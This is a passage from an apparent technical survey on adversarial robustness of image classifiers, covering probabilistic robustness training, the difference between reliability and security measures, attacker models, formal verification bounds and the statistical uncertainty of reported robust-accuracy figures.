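The first is AT-PR, from *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For each training image, the algorithm runs PGD from several random starting points to find adversarial examples. From each example, it then moves back down the loss until the model's answer becomes correct, and records the distance covered. It trains on the example with the longest distance, because that example probably lies deep inside a large region of errors. Random noise is more likely to land in a large region than in a small one, even if the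 loss in the small one is higher.

In PRBench, a ResNet-18 trained with AT-PR has a clean accuracy of 86.35%, a robust accuracy of 44.01% and a PR of 95.46% at radius 0.12. Compared with PGD training, AT-PR scores 2.5 points higher on clean images, 2.3 points lower under AutoAttack and slightly higher under noise, but takes more than five times as long to train. According to the abstract of its paper, AT-PR has a smaller trade-off in generalisation, but its PR gap here is 11.7 points, about the same as PGD's. A likely reason is that the widest error region also contains the highest loss for about 90% of inputs, so the two methods often train on similar examples.

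KL-PGD, an adversarial-training variant that Zhang and colleagues built as a diagnostic, is a competitor to AT-PR that takes about a sixth of the training time. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the model's output probabilities, then trains on it in the usual way. Its clean accuracy (87.55%) and robust accuracy (44.77%) are higher than AT-PR's, and its PR at radius 0.12 (94.72%) is slightly lower.

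The second method, Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAT), dates from September 2026. Andi Zhang led that work, while Yi Zhang led both PRBench and AT-PR. It starts from a lower bound on PR, which Zhang and colleagues write as a divergence between two distributions. The bound simplifies to

$$PR \ge 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\ell_{\min}},$$

where 𝔼[ℓ] is the average loss under random noise and ℓ<sub>min</sub> is the lowest loss at any misclassified input. If every error costs at least ℓ<sub>min</sub>, errors can't be frequent while the average cost is low. A misclassified image gives its correct label a probability of at most one half, so with cross-entropy ℓ<sub>min</sub> is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.069 under noise therefore guarantees a PR of at least 90%.

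Going by the bound alone, one would minimise the average loss under noise, as noise augmentation does. In practice, PAT instead starts from a random image and takes 100 steps, each of which adds a little random noise and moves the image towards the original and towards higher loss. This produces a random adversarial example rather than the worst one the search could find. Training then weights each example in proportion to e<sup>−0.001ℓ</sup>, so examples with very high losses count for less.

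For ResNet-18, PAT and standard PGD training compare as follows. The attack is 20-step PGD with a limit of 8/255.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | PR, noise scale 0.1 | PR, noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 54.50% | 22.48% | 89.27% | 46.90% |
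| CIFAR-100 | PAT | 53.54% | 17.50% | 90.77% | 59.78% |

Here the two measures move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10, PAT gains 3.6 points of PR at the larger noise scale but loses 13.3 points of robust accuracy. The gains are slight at the smaller noise scale, and they apply only to large disturbances, since the two scales are more than three times and more than six times the attack's limit.

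Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the weights, which they say stop the model from concentrating on extreme cases. The weights seem too mild for that, since an example with a loss of 10 still gets 99% of the weight of one with a loss of 0. Removing the weights lowered PR at scale 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98% for a wider network on CIFAR-100, but raised it very slightly for ResNet-18 on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues report no figures for variation between training runs, so the gentler choice of adversarial examples may well matter more than the weights. The method is also slow, taking about 7 minutes per pass through CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor, or nearly 12 hours for a full training run.

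### What "model security" assumes

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues describe PR as a way to quantify "model security". They call the probability of an error under noise the attack success probability, and they equate raising PR with improving a model's "intrinsic security".

This wording assumes an attacker who submits one perturbation drawn at random from the noise distribution. The distribution depends on the original image but not on the model, so it can't represent an attacker who picks a perturbation because it causes an error. The procedure that generates PAT's training examples does use the model, since it follows the gradient of the loss.

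Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the PAT network misclassifies 67% of the test images, compared with 54% for the network with standard adversarial training. PR ranks the PAT network higher at every noise scale in the results. That ranking is relevant if the disturbance is sensor noise, which doesn't depend on the model's weaknesses, but it favours the wrong network if the threat is an attacker with a copy of the classifier.

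## Why does a security question need a different quantity from a reliability question?

PAT's better score under noise and worse score under attack illustrate a general problem. A reliability figure is valid only if inputs occur independently of where the model fails. An attacker picks an input because the model fails on it, so the figure gives no upper bound on how often the attacker succeeds.

### Why a small failure probability does not stop an attacker

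Call the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong its failure region, F. The reliability figure is

$$p = \Pr_{x\sim D}[x\in F],$$

where D is the operational profile. Weather, traffic and sensor noise determine D, and none of them depends on where F lies. Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, describe the usual model as a set of independent random processes with known distributions. They accept it for physical hardware faults and, roughly, for most software bugs, but not for attacks.

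An attacker's inputs follow some other distribution, A, which can depend on F. The reliability figure carries over to A only as far as A resembles D:

$$\Pr_{x\sim A}[x\in F] \le M\,p,$$

where M is the largest factor by which any input is likelier under A than under D. In the earlier example of two towns, heavy rain was six times as common in the second, so M was 6, and the misreading rate rose by a factor of about 5.5. But someone who has found an adversarial example can submit it every time. All of A then sits on one input that D almost never produces, no useful M exists, and the failure rate is 100% whatever p was.

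Suppose the failure region has a probability of 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> and the system handles a million inputs a day. In ordinary use, the average wait for a failure is a million days, or about 2,700 years. But an attacker who knows one input in the region can cause a failure on every attempt.

The attacker still has to find the region. Drawing inputs at random from the profile would take 10<sup>12</sup> attempts on average, which is 32 years at a thousand per second. A guided search can be far quicker. In the linear example, noise caused an error about 3 times in 10 million, but the gradient points directly to the nearest error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites a result on an artificial dataset in which an adversary reliably found errors even though the model's test error was below 10<sup>-8</sup>. The attacker also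 has to search only once, because the same input may work again and other people can copy it.

That paper's co-authors disagree about how much the size of the failure region matters. Most hold that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should, if anything, be easier to attack. But Ian Goodfellow, another co-author, argues in a separate subsection that volume is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His example is an attack that takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. The points it can reach have no volume, but for most undefended models they contain an error with very high probability. Volume does matter against an attacker who guesses at random, but Goodfellow has the better argument about attackers who follow the gradient, and the PAT results support him.

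### Who moves first

Gilmer and colleagues describe the difference in terms of who goes first. If the attacker must commit to a method before seeing the model, that method defines a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the defender goes first, one model must withstand every distribution an attacker might choose after studying it.

Imagine two sign classifiers, one that stickers never fool but projected light always does, and another with the opposite weakness. If the attacker commits first, the defender installs the right classifier and the error rate is 0. If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the matching weakness and the error rate is 1. In general,

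$$\max_{A}\min_{f}\Pr_{x\sim A}[f\text{ errs}] \;\le\; \min_{f}\max_{A}\Pr_{x\sim A}[f\text{ errs}].$$

If the defender chooses a model after seeing the attack, it is enough that each attack has some model that resists it. If the attacker instead chooses an attack after seeing the model, a single model must resist every attack, which is a much stronger claim.

The right-hand side also connects the two families of measure. For a single image x with perturbation set S(x),

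$$\max_{A \text{ on } \mathcal{S}(x)}\Pr_{x'\sim A}[f(x')\ne y] = \max_{x'\in \mathcal{S}(x)} I\{f(x')\ne y\}.$$

An attacker who can choose the distribution of perturbations does best by putting all the probability on one adversarial example, if there is one. Worst-case robustness is therefore also a failure probability, but under a distribution the attacker chooses. Some of the measures from finance correspond to an attacker with limited influence. If the attacker can make any perturbation at most 1/ρ times as likely as it is under the noise, the highest failure probability they can reach is q/ρ, capped at 1, where q is the failure probability under the noise. This is the CVaR of the 0–1 loss, so CVaR at ρ = 0.01 describes an attacker who can raise likelihoods by at most a factor of 100. It's hard to think of a real attacker with exactly that limit, but the formula shows what we would have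 to assume about an attacker to use a CVaR figure for security.

### Attacker effort in place of time

Reliability engineers were considering whether their methods could apply to security long before research on adversarial examples. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted to measure how well a system resists attack in use, whereas security ratings at the time mostly reflected the safeguards developers had built in. They compared a security breach to a system failure, a vulnerability to a fault, and the population of attackers, together with normal use, to the usage environment.

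Time had no good counterpart. A system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach, and an attacker can spend months studying a copy without touching the original. A bribe succeeds or fails at once, depending on its size. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the effort the attacker spends, which covers money, hours, experience and ability. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

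$$R(e) = \Pr(E > e),$$

the probability that the system has resisted an attack on which someone has spent effort e. An owner who wants to know the chance of a breach within a year also needs a second model, of how much effort attackers will spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues set that second model aside because it describes the environment more than the system.

The simplest reliability model assumes that failures occur at a constant rate. The security equivalent is R(e) = exp(−λe), where λ is the breach rate per unit of effort e. If a breach takes 200 hours of work on average, the system survives a 40-hour attack with probability 0.82. Littlewood and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the rate would stay constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the rate should fall as those ideas run out. But attackers also learn from failure, which raises the rate.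 For example, someone guessing one of 10,000 passwords without repeats has a 1 in 10,000 chance on the first guess and, having ruled out 9,900 wrong ones, a 1 in 100 chance on the next. The two effects might cancel out, but only data could settle that. R(e) might not even fall to zero, since some systems might survive unlimited effort.

The constant-rate model also implies that a hundred attackers who each spend two hours are as dangerous as one who spends 200 hours. Littlewood and colleagues ask whether this is reasonable. The equivalence would fail if attackers shared what they learned, or if they all tried the same few ideas.

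Two difficulties in measuring security apply directly to machine-learning models. First, security never has a fixed operational profile. Attackers invent methods that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start, and abandon methods that stop working, so the distribution of inputs changes in response to the system. Second, the owner and the attacker are uncertain about different things. An owner might know every weakness and still not know which attacks will come, while the attacker knows which attacks are coming but not what effect they will have. The two can reasonably give different probabilities for the same breach, so a report has to state whose probability it gives.

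Littlewood and colleagues concluded that they were far from a theory that could assign such numbers to particular systems. They suggested experiments with "tame" attackers, and Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, ran two to investigate the problems of measuring effort and reward. Effort is also the better variable for a classifier. "No adversarial example found in 10,000 queries by a tester without access to the model's internals" is a clearer security result than a failure probability under noise. Evaluators often convert effort into a points score, which raises separate problems.

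### Zhao's mapping and its limits

Zhao pairs worst-case measures with security and probabilistic ones with safety. To link probabilistic robustness to safety, he says, engineers first choose a reliability measure for the system, such as failures per hour for a flight controller or failures per demand for an emergency shutdown. They then express that measure as a function of the model's probabilistic robustness, accounting for backups and for dependence between failures. They also have to match the noise to the operational profile, take the radius from the system's specification, and define an error by what counts as a system failure. Zhao says that how to do all this rigorously is an open research question.

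He gives no comparable steps for the link to security, and it isn't obvious what they would be. Suppose a classifier has a robust accuracy of 46%. An attacker who needs only one misread stop sign and can choose which sign to attack will pick one from the other 54%.

Zhao also treats safety and reliability as the same for statistical purposes, because any failure of a safety-critical system could be unsafe. That works for accidental failures but not for deliberately caused ones. It is more accurate to choose the measure according to who or what selects the input, using a probability when the selection doesn't depend on the model's weaknesses and a worst case when someone exploits them.

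Many systems face both ordinary inputs and inputs chosen by an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which adversarial logit pairing outperforms an undefended model only if attackers, using the stated attack, are present at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation for the benchmark's ResNet-18, using clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, gives a break-even point of 19%, below which the ordinary network makes fewer total errors than the PGD-trained one. However, an error chosen by an attacker may do more harm than a random one, which would lower the break-even point. The attackers' share also isn't constant, because attackers return to systems they can beat.

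### Do attackers stay inside a norm ball?

Even for security, the value of a worst-case figure depends on how well its perturbation set matches what attackers can do. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop or re-film the video, and their viewers put up with it. Malware authors can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. An attacker can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning.

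They also tested what was then the strongest defence for images of handwritten digits, a network trained against L<sub>∞</sub> changes of up to 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered background pixels but left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors. Finding one took a median of six queries and required no access to the model's internals.

In the simplest attack Gilmer and colleagues describe, the attacker submits unperturbed images and hopes the model misclassifies one. Adversarial training can make this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on such images. The attack would succeed about three times as often against the benchmark's PGD-trained ResNet-18 as against the ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, unless a defender knows what attackers can do, greater robustness has no clear relationship to security.

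Their evidence is a strong case against small norm balls, but it doesn't favour probabilistic measures. A bag over the sign is a worst-case input from a larger set, and PR under pixel noise is even less informative about it. The set should instead be derived from the threat model, for instance every sticker layout that covers up to a tenth of the sign. Such a set is harder to search than a norm ball, so the result will be weaker evidence for a more relevant claim. The choice of norm needs the same care. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) uses six kinds of attack on ballot classifiers, because robustness under the L<sub>∞</sub> norm doesn't guarantee robustness under others, and treats the most effective norm for printed attacks as an open question.

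Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness within a norm ball is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved. It is necessary only if the attacker can make the changes that the norm ball allows. An attacker who uploads image files can set every pixel, but one who can only put stickers on a physical object can't. Rando and colleagues see no meaningful equivalent of the norm ball for language models. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt was, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to.

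### Attackers who cannot search

A further objection is that most attackers never run the search that worst-case measures assume. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined phishing pages and found simple, decades-old evasion techniques like those described earlier. Real systems also surround a model with other defences. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, the first of which are meant to block large-scale attacks such as repeated querying. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove the claim in their title.

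Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They found that research papers often assume more queries and more access than real systems allow, but that all six attack types they studied were still relevant in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a stronger argument about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't query and whose input features constrain one another. It argues that the practical attacks on these detectors are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model.

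If an attacker can't search for the model's weaknesses, their inputs don't depend on those weaknesses, and a probability is the right measure. That probability has to be calculated over the attacker's own distribution of inputs. It could be estimated from a million of last month's phishing pages, but not from random pixel noise. The assurance case would also need evidence that attackers will remain unable to search. Hiding the gradient isn't enough because, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out, an attacker can try random changes and keep the best.

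Road signs provide the most direct test. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) built published attacks designed to hide signs from a classifier, using publicly available substitute models, and tested them on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain systems.

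The 6.67% is an average over combinations that the researchers chose. An attacker who learns which two combinations work can use only those and succeed every time against that vehicle and sign. The argument about single inputs therefore also applies to whole attacks.

Wang, Xie and colleagues identify one likely reason for the failures. Commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the vehicle passes it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it, while an attack that fakes a sign has to succeed only once. Suppose there are ten such moments, independent of each other. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall only 35% of the time. A faking attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall 65% of the time. Independence is doubtful, since the same sticker is in view throughout,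 but the example shows how much an attack's success rate against a classifier can differ from its success rate against a vehicle.

### Safety claims that need worst-case evidence

Some claims about accidents also need more than an average failure probability. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 stop signs equally often, and its classifier always misreads one of them because of a mural on the wall behind it. The failure probability per encounter is 1 in 100,000, the same as for a classifier that misreads every sign with that probability. But every vehicle misreads the sign by the mural. A second camera running the same classifier would probably misread it too. If the cameras failed independently, the chance that both would fail in a given encounter would be 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>, but here it stays near 1 in 100,000. To support a claim that no junction is especially dangerous, engineers have to look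 for the worst sign. A certified radius around each sign's image would be useful evidence.

Conditions can also change. The bound M × p covers a new town or a wetter winter if engineers can justify a value for M. If they can't, the claim can combine a worst case over conditions with a probability within each one. For example, it could state that the classifier misreads at most one stop sign in 10,000 at every rate of rainfall up to 50 millimetres an hour. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security want developers to estimate at the planning stage how robust a system must be to malicious inputs or to inputs from a distribution absent from training.

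### How cryptography uses probability

Security doesn't always require a guarantee of zero failures. Cryptographers accept a small probability of a break, but they define it differently from a reliability engineer. In simplified form, a cipher is secure if

$$\text{for every attacker } B \text{ with at most } t \text{ steps of work},\quad \Pr_{k}[B \text{ breaks the cipher with key } k] \le \alpha.$$

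The probability is over the key k, which the defender draws at random and keeps secret, and it has to be at most α for each attacker separately. For a 128-bit key, if no method beats trying keys one by one, an attacker who can try 2<sup>80</sup> of them succeeds with probability 2<sup>−48</sup>, or about 4 in 10<sup>15</sup>. Nobody has proved this assumption for most practical ciphers. Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, contrasts this kind of guarantee, which has explicit assumptions, with the usual evidence for machine-learning models, which is that testers attacked the model and failed. He notes that such evidence can go out of date because future attackers will be better.

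A 40-bit key makes a direct comparison with the failure region in the earlier example possible. One guess at the key succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>, the same as the chance that a random input lands in the failure region. But the guesser can't improve on those odds by studying the cipher, because the key is random and the cipher's design reveals nothing about it. The failure region is a fixed property of the classifier, and anyone with a copy can look for it. (A 40-bit key is still too short, because 10<sup>12</sup> guesses are well within reach. That is why the definition includes a work limit.)

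In a cipher's security claim, "for every attacker" must come before "the probability over keys". The claim is that any given attacker succeeds for at most a tiny share of keys. It would be false to claim that for most keys no attacker succeeds, because for every key there is an attacker who happens to have that key written down. An ordinary classifier has no key to average over. Its weights are fixed after training and it gives the same answer to the same image every time, so an attacker who has an adversarial example written down will always succeed.

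Keeping the weights secret helps, but it isn't equivalent to having a key, because an owner can replace a leaked key in seconds but has to retrain a model to replace it. Even then, adversarial examples built on a substitute model may still work on the new one. A randomised classifier does make random choices at each query, and a claim about its robustness can average over them, provided that the stated probability is over those choices.

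## How uncertain is a reported robust-accuracy figure?

Security claims about an ordinary classifier usually rest on robust accuracy, a single percentage such as the 46.34% that the PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored under AutoAttack. A stronger attack, different test images, a different training seed, or different floating-point rounding could each have changed that number. Randomised classifiers add further variation. The effects range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 60 points, and the statistical interval that papers sometimes report covers only the choice of test images.

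### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from verifiers

Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy of the test set.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists, and it errs the other way. If it runs out of time, the image counts as uncertified even though it may be perfectly robust. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, is a lower bound:

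$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The gap between the two bounds consists of images with neither a robustness proof nor a known adversarial example. A claim that at least 60% of images are robust must rest on the lower bound. An attack can refute that claim, but a failed attack supports it only as far as we trust the search to find adversarial examples.

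*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the usual source of the upper bound. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, and a third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square, keeps the change if it moves the model's scores closer to an error, and repeats with smaller squares. Using different attacks helps because some fail badly on some models, and two attacks with the same success rate can succeed on different images.

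AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable, but an attack tailored to one model may reduce its measured accuracy further. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences, therefore lists the best known accuracy for each defence alongside its AutoAttack figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### How a verifier proves robustness

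A verifier must show that the correct label's score stays above every other score across the whole perturbation set. Checking this exactly can take time exponential in the network's size, so verifiers start with approximate bounds that are quick to compute and never certify a non-robust input.

The simplest proof method passes intervals through the network layer by layer. Suppose two inputs a and b each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer computes max(a − b, 0) and max(b − a, 0). Each result lies between 0 and 0.2, so interval arithmetic allows their sum to reach 0.4. But only one can be positive at a time, so the sum never exceeds 0.2. If the correct label's lead is 0.3 minus that sum, the intervals allow a lead of −0.1 and the proof fails, although the true lead never falls below 0.1.

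α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, uses linear bounds instead. In the example, the two results are at most (a − b)/2 + 0.1 and (b − a)/2 + 0.1. When the program adds these, a and b cancel and leave 0.2, so the proof succeeds.

In a large network, the linear bounds are often still too loose. α,β-CROWN first tightens them by adjusting their slopes (the α in its name). It then picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately, using more adjustable numbers (the β) to include each case's condition in the bounds. Each split can double the number of cases, so on hard images the program runs until its time limit.

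### How far apart are the bounds?

The gap depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares methods of certified training, which trains a network to do well on a verifier's bounds as well as on the images an attack finds. The paper's own method, AD-CERT, and an earlier one, CC-DIST, both train the network partly to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" network.

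| Dataset and L<sub>∞</sub> limit | Training | Certified by α,β-CROWN | Survived AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 65.20% | 68.38% | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 59.80% | 69.97% | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 35.60% | 36.46% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-DIST | 34.55% | 35.69% | 1.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 27.68% | 30.68% | 3.0 |
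| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 23.57% | 32.66% | 9.1 |

At a perturbation limit of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-DIST has higher accuracy under attack than AD-CERT but lower verified accuracy. Its range of possible robust accuracy therefore contains AD-CERT's, so on these figures either network could be the more robust one.

For networks with only adversarial training, the gap can be almost as wide as possible. The teacher for the 2/255 limit scored 72.41% under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues list its certified accuracy as about zero. This reflects how difficult the proofs are and is not evidence that the network lacks robustness. Ten images also give only a rough estimate of what the verifier can prove, since zero successes in ten tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. The ResNet-18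 that scored 46.34% is the same kind of network, and its figure comes with no lower bound.

More computing time narrows the gap slowly. Ladner and colleagues report results for six certifiably trained networks, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Between 1.32% and 14.33% of the images remained undecided, depending on the network. The highest share was for a wide network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. α,β-CROWN certified 60.28% of the images for that network, so the true figure lies between 60.28% and 74.61% if its verdicts on the decided images are right. The 1,433 undecided images alone took more than 16 days of computing.

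The lower bound from a verifier sometimes equals the upper bound from an attack. In one comparison in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), two verifiers and a PGD attack all gave 39.50% for a network on 200 CIFAR-10 test images. That settles the network's robust accuracy on those images, but the sample is too small to give a precise estimate for other images.

### What the choice of test images adds

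If the test images are a random sample of the images a claim covers, the number that survive follows a binomial distribution. For a measured share p̂ on n images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% robust accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±9.8 points with 100 images, ±3.1 points with 1,000 and ±1.0 point with 10,000. Halving the width requires four times as many images. For the network with 39.50% robust accuracy on 200 images, the interval is ±6.8 points, even though the attack and the verifiers agree exactly on the 39.50% figure.

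The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If 98 of 100 images survive, it gives a range of 95.3% to 100.7%, which includes impossible values. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes any true share that would make a count this high or higher, or this low or lower, too unlikely. Here it gives 93.0% to 99.8%.

When both bounds are available, the interval should take its lower end from the certified share and its upper end from the share that survived the attack. For AD-CERT at 2/255 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that gives 64.3% to 69.3%. Most of this width comes from images that were neither certified nor successfully attacked, so collecting more test images would barely narrow the interval.

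Both formulas assume independent draws. Fifty frames from one video of a stop sign are closer to one observation than to fifty, so an interval computed with n = 50 is much too narrow.

A confidence interval around a robust-accuracy figure can't correct for a weak attack. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) tested a handwritten-digit classifier trained against L<sub>∞</sub> perturbations. Under L<sub>2</sub> perturbations of size 2.5, one run of PGD left 69.2% of images correctly classified. With 10,000 test images, the 95% interval around that figure is 68.3% to 70.1%. Square Attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2.4%. The network's gradients had misled PGD, a problem known as gradient masking. More test images would have narrowed the interval without correcting this error.

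### Worst result or average over restarts

Most attacks start at a random point or make random choices, so a second run can succeed where the first failed. In the same experiment, an image counted as robust only if every PGD run failed on it. By that measure, 69.2% of images were robust after one run, 51.3% after ten and 36.0% after a hundred. Even a hundred runs of PGD fooled the model on far fewer images than one run of Square Attack, so restarts are a poor substitute for a different kind of attack.

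Repeated runs can also go into an average, which estimates something else. Let s<sub>i</sub> be the probability that one run of the attack fools the model on image i. Over R runs, the expected values of the two summaries are

$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-s_i), \qquad \text{worst per image: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-s_i)^R.$$

The average robust accuracy does not depend on the number of runs, R, but the worst-per-image figure falls as R increases, towards the share of images on which the attack never succeeds.

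Suppose 500 of 1,000 images are truly robust and each attack run has a 10% chance of fooling the model on each of the others. A single run gives a robust accuracy of about 95%. Averaging over ten runs reduces the standard error to about 0.2 points, but the estimate stays at about 95%, far above the true 50%. Counting an image as robust only if it survives all ten runs lowers the estimate to about 67%, and requiring it to survive a hundred runs lowers it to the true 50%.

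A worst-case claim needs the worst result for each image across repeated attack runs. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored their hardest tests this way, counting an attack as successful if any of 50 runs succeeded. The average across runs is the right figure for claims about how often an attacker with a single run would succeed.

The spread between runs is a useful check on the attack, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty in robust accuracy. Over ten runs with different random seeds, Square Attack gave a mean robust accuracy of 16.0% on the digit network at an L<sub>2</sub> size of 2, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The share of images that survived all ten runs could be far below 16%, because each run may have failed to fool the network on different images.

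### How much does the training seed matter?

Training also involves random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and changed only the random seed. They gave α,β-CROWN five minutes per image to prove robustness on the same 100 test images. The networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified robustness at an L<sub>∞</sub> radius of 0.007 had a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

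The choice of images can't explain this, because every network was tested on the same ones. Even separate random samples of 100 images would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points. So the effect is real for these networks, but the contrast between 0.057 and 28.9 exaggerates it, because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They did this to make the comparison of robustness fairer, but it also forced the test accuracies to be nearly equal.

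The variation between seeds also depends on the radius. Mean certified robustness fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, and the standard deviation was highest between them. Because the mean falls so steeply there, small differences in the radius to which each network is robust produce large differences in the percentage. Judging by the slope of the mean, a difference of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference in radius of about 0.001. Much the same result could be described less alarmingly as a certified radius that varies by about 15% between seeds.

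These were also four-layer networks with ordinary training. Their robustness collapses at radii far below 0.1 and 0.3. At those two radii, AD-CERT networks reach certified accuracies of 98.5% and 94.0% on the same dataset. The experiment doesn't show whether networks trained for certification vary as much, which weakens Le and Cao's comparison with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvements ranged from 2 to 10 points. But none of the 11 gave a confidence interval, and Le and Cao are right to ask for one.

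Ten seeds also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The usual formula puts the true value between about 20 and 53 points, though the standard deviation of a percentage cannot exceed 50. Finally, certified robustness is a lower bound, so some of the networks may have scored lower because they were harder to verify within five minutes, even if they were no less robust.

On a second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars with and without frost, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii and 11.8 points at the sixth. If all ten networks were equally robust overall but failed on different images, chance could produce a spread of 4 to 5 points. So at most radii there is little sign that some seeds gave a generally more robust network than others.

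### Does seed variance matter for one deployed model?

An assurance case for a vehicle concerns one set of weights. If a verifier has proved that those weights classify a given image correctly under every allowed perturbation, the proof holds even if another training seed would have produced a worse network. Seed variance matters for claims about a training method, such as "AD-CERT gives more robust networks than CC-DIST", because the network tested is only one of many that the method could have produced.

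Le and Cao object to choosing the seed with the best certified robustness. They regard it as tuning on the test results, and they doubt that a network whose robustness depends on a lucky seed has learned the structure of the problem. The first objection is sound, but testing the chosen network on new images solves the problem. Suppose ten networks all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and we test each on its own random sample of 100 images. The best score will average about 58% by chance. If we then test the winner on new images, its expected score is 50%. The second objection could matter for a claim about unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't weaken a proof that the network is robust on a particular image.

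Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that scores well on some images scores well on others, by splitting the 100 images into halves and correlating the networks' scores on the two halves. On MNIST the correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99, so choosing the best seed would have given a network that really was more robust. On the Mars images they were between 0.31 and 0.83, and Le and Cao conclude that a seed's advantage may not carry over to new data. But a score on 50 images is noisy, and with ten networks a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The Mars result is too uncertain to support a conclusion either way.

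Seed variance affects a deployed system when its weights change. If a manufacturer retrains the sign classifier every month, each version is a new draw, and last month's robust accuracy is weak evidence about this month's network. The manufacturer can test every version before release, or estimate the spread from many training runs and claim only the robust accuracy that nearly all of them achieve. Testing every version gives stronger evidence, but verification may take too much computation.

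### Rounding errors and hardware

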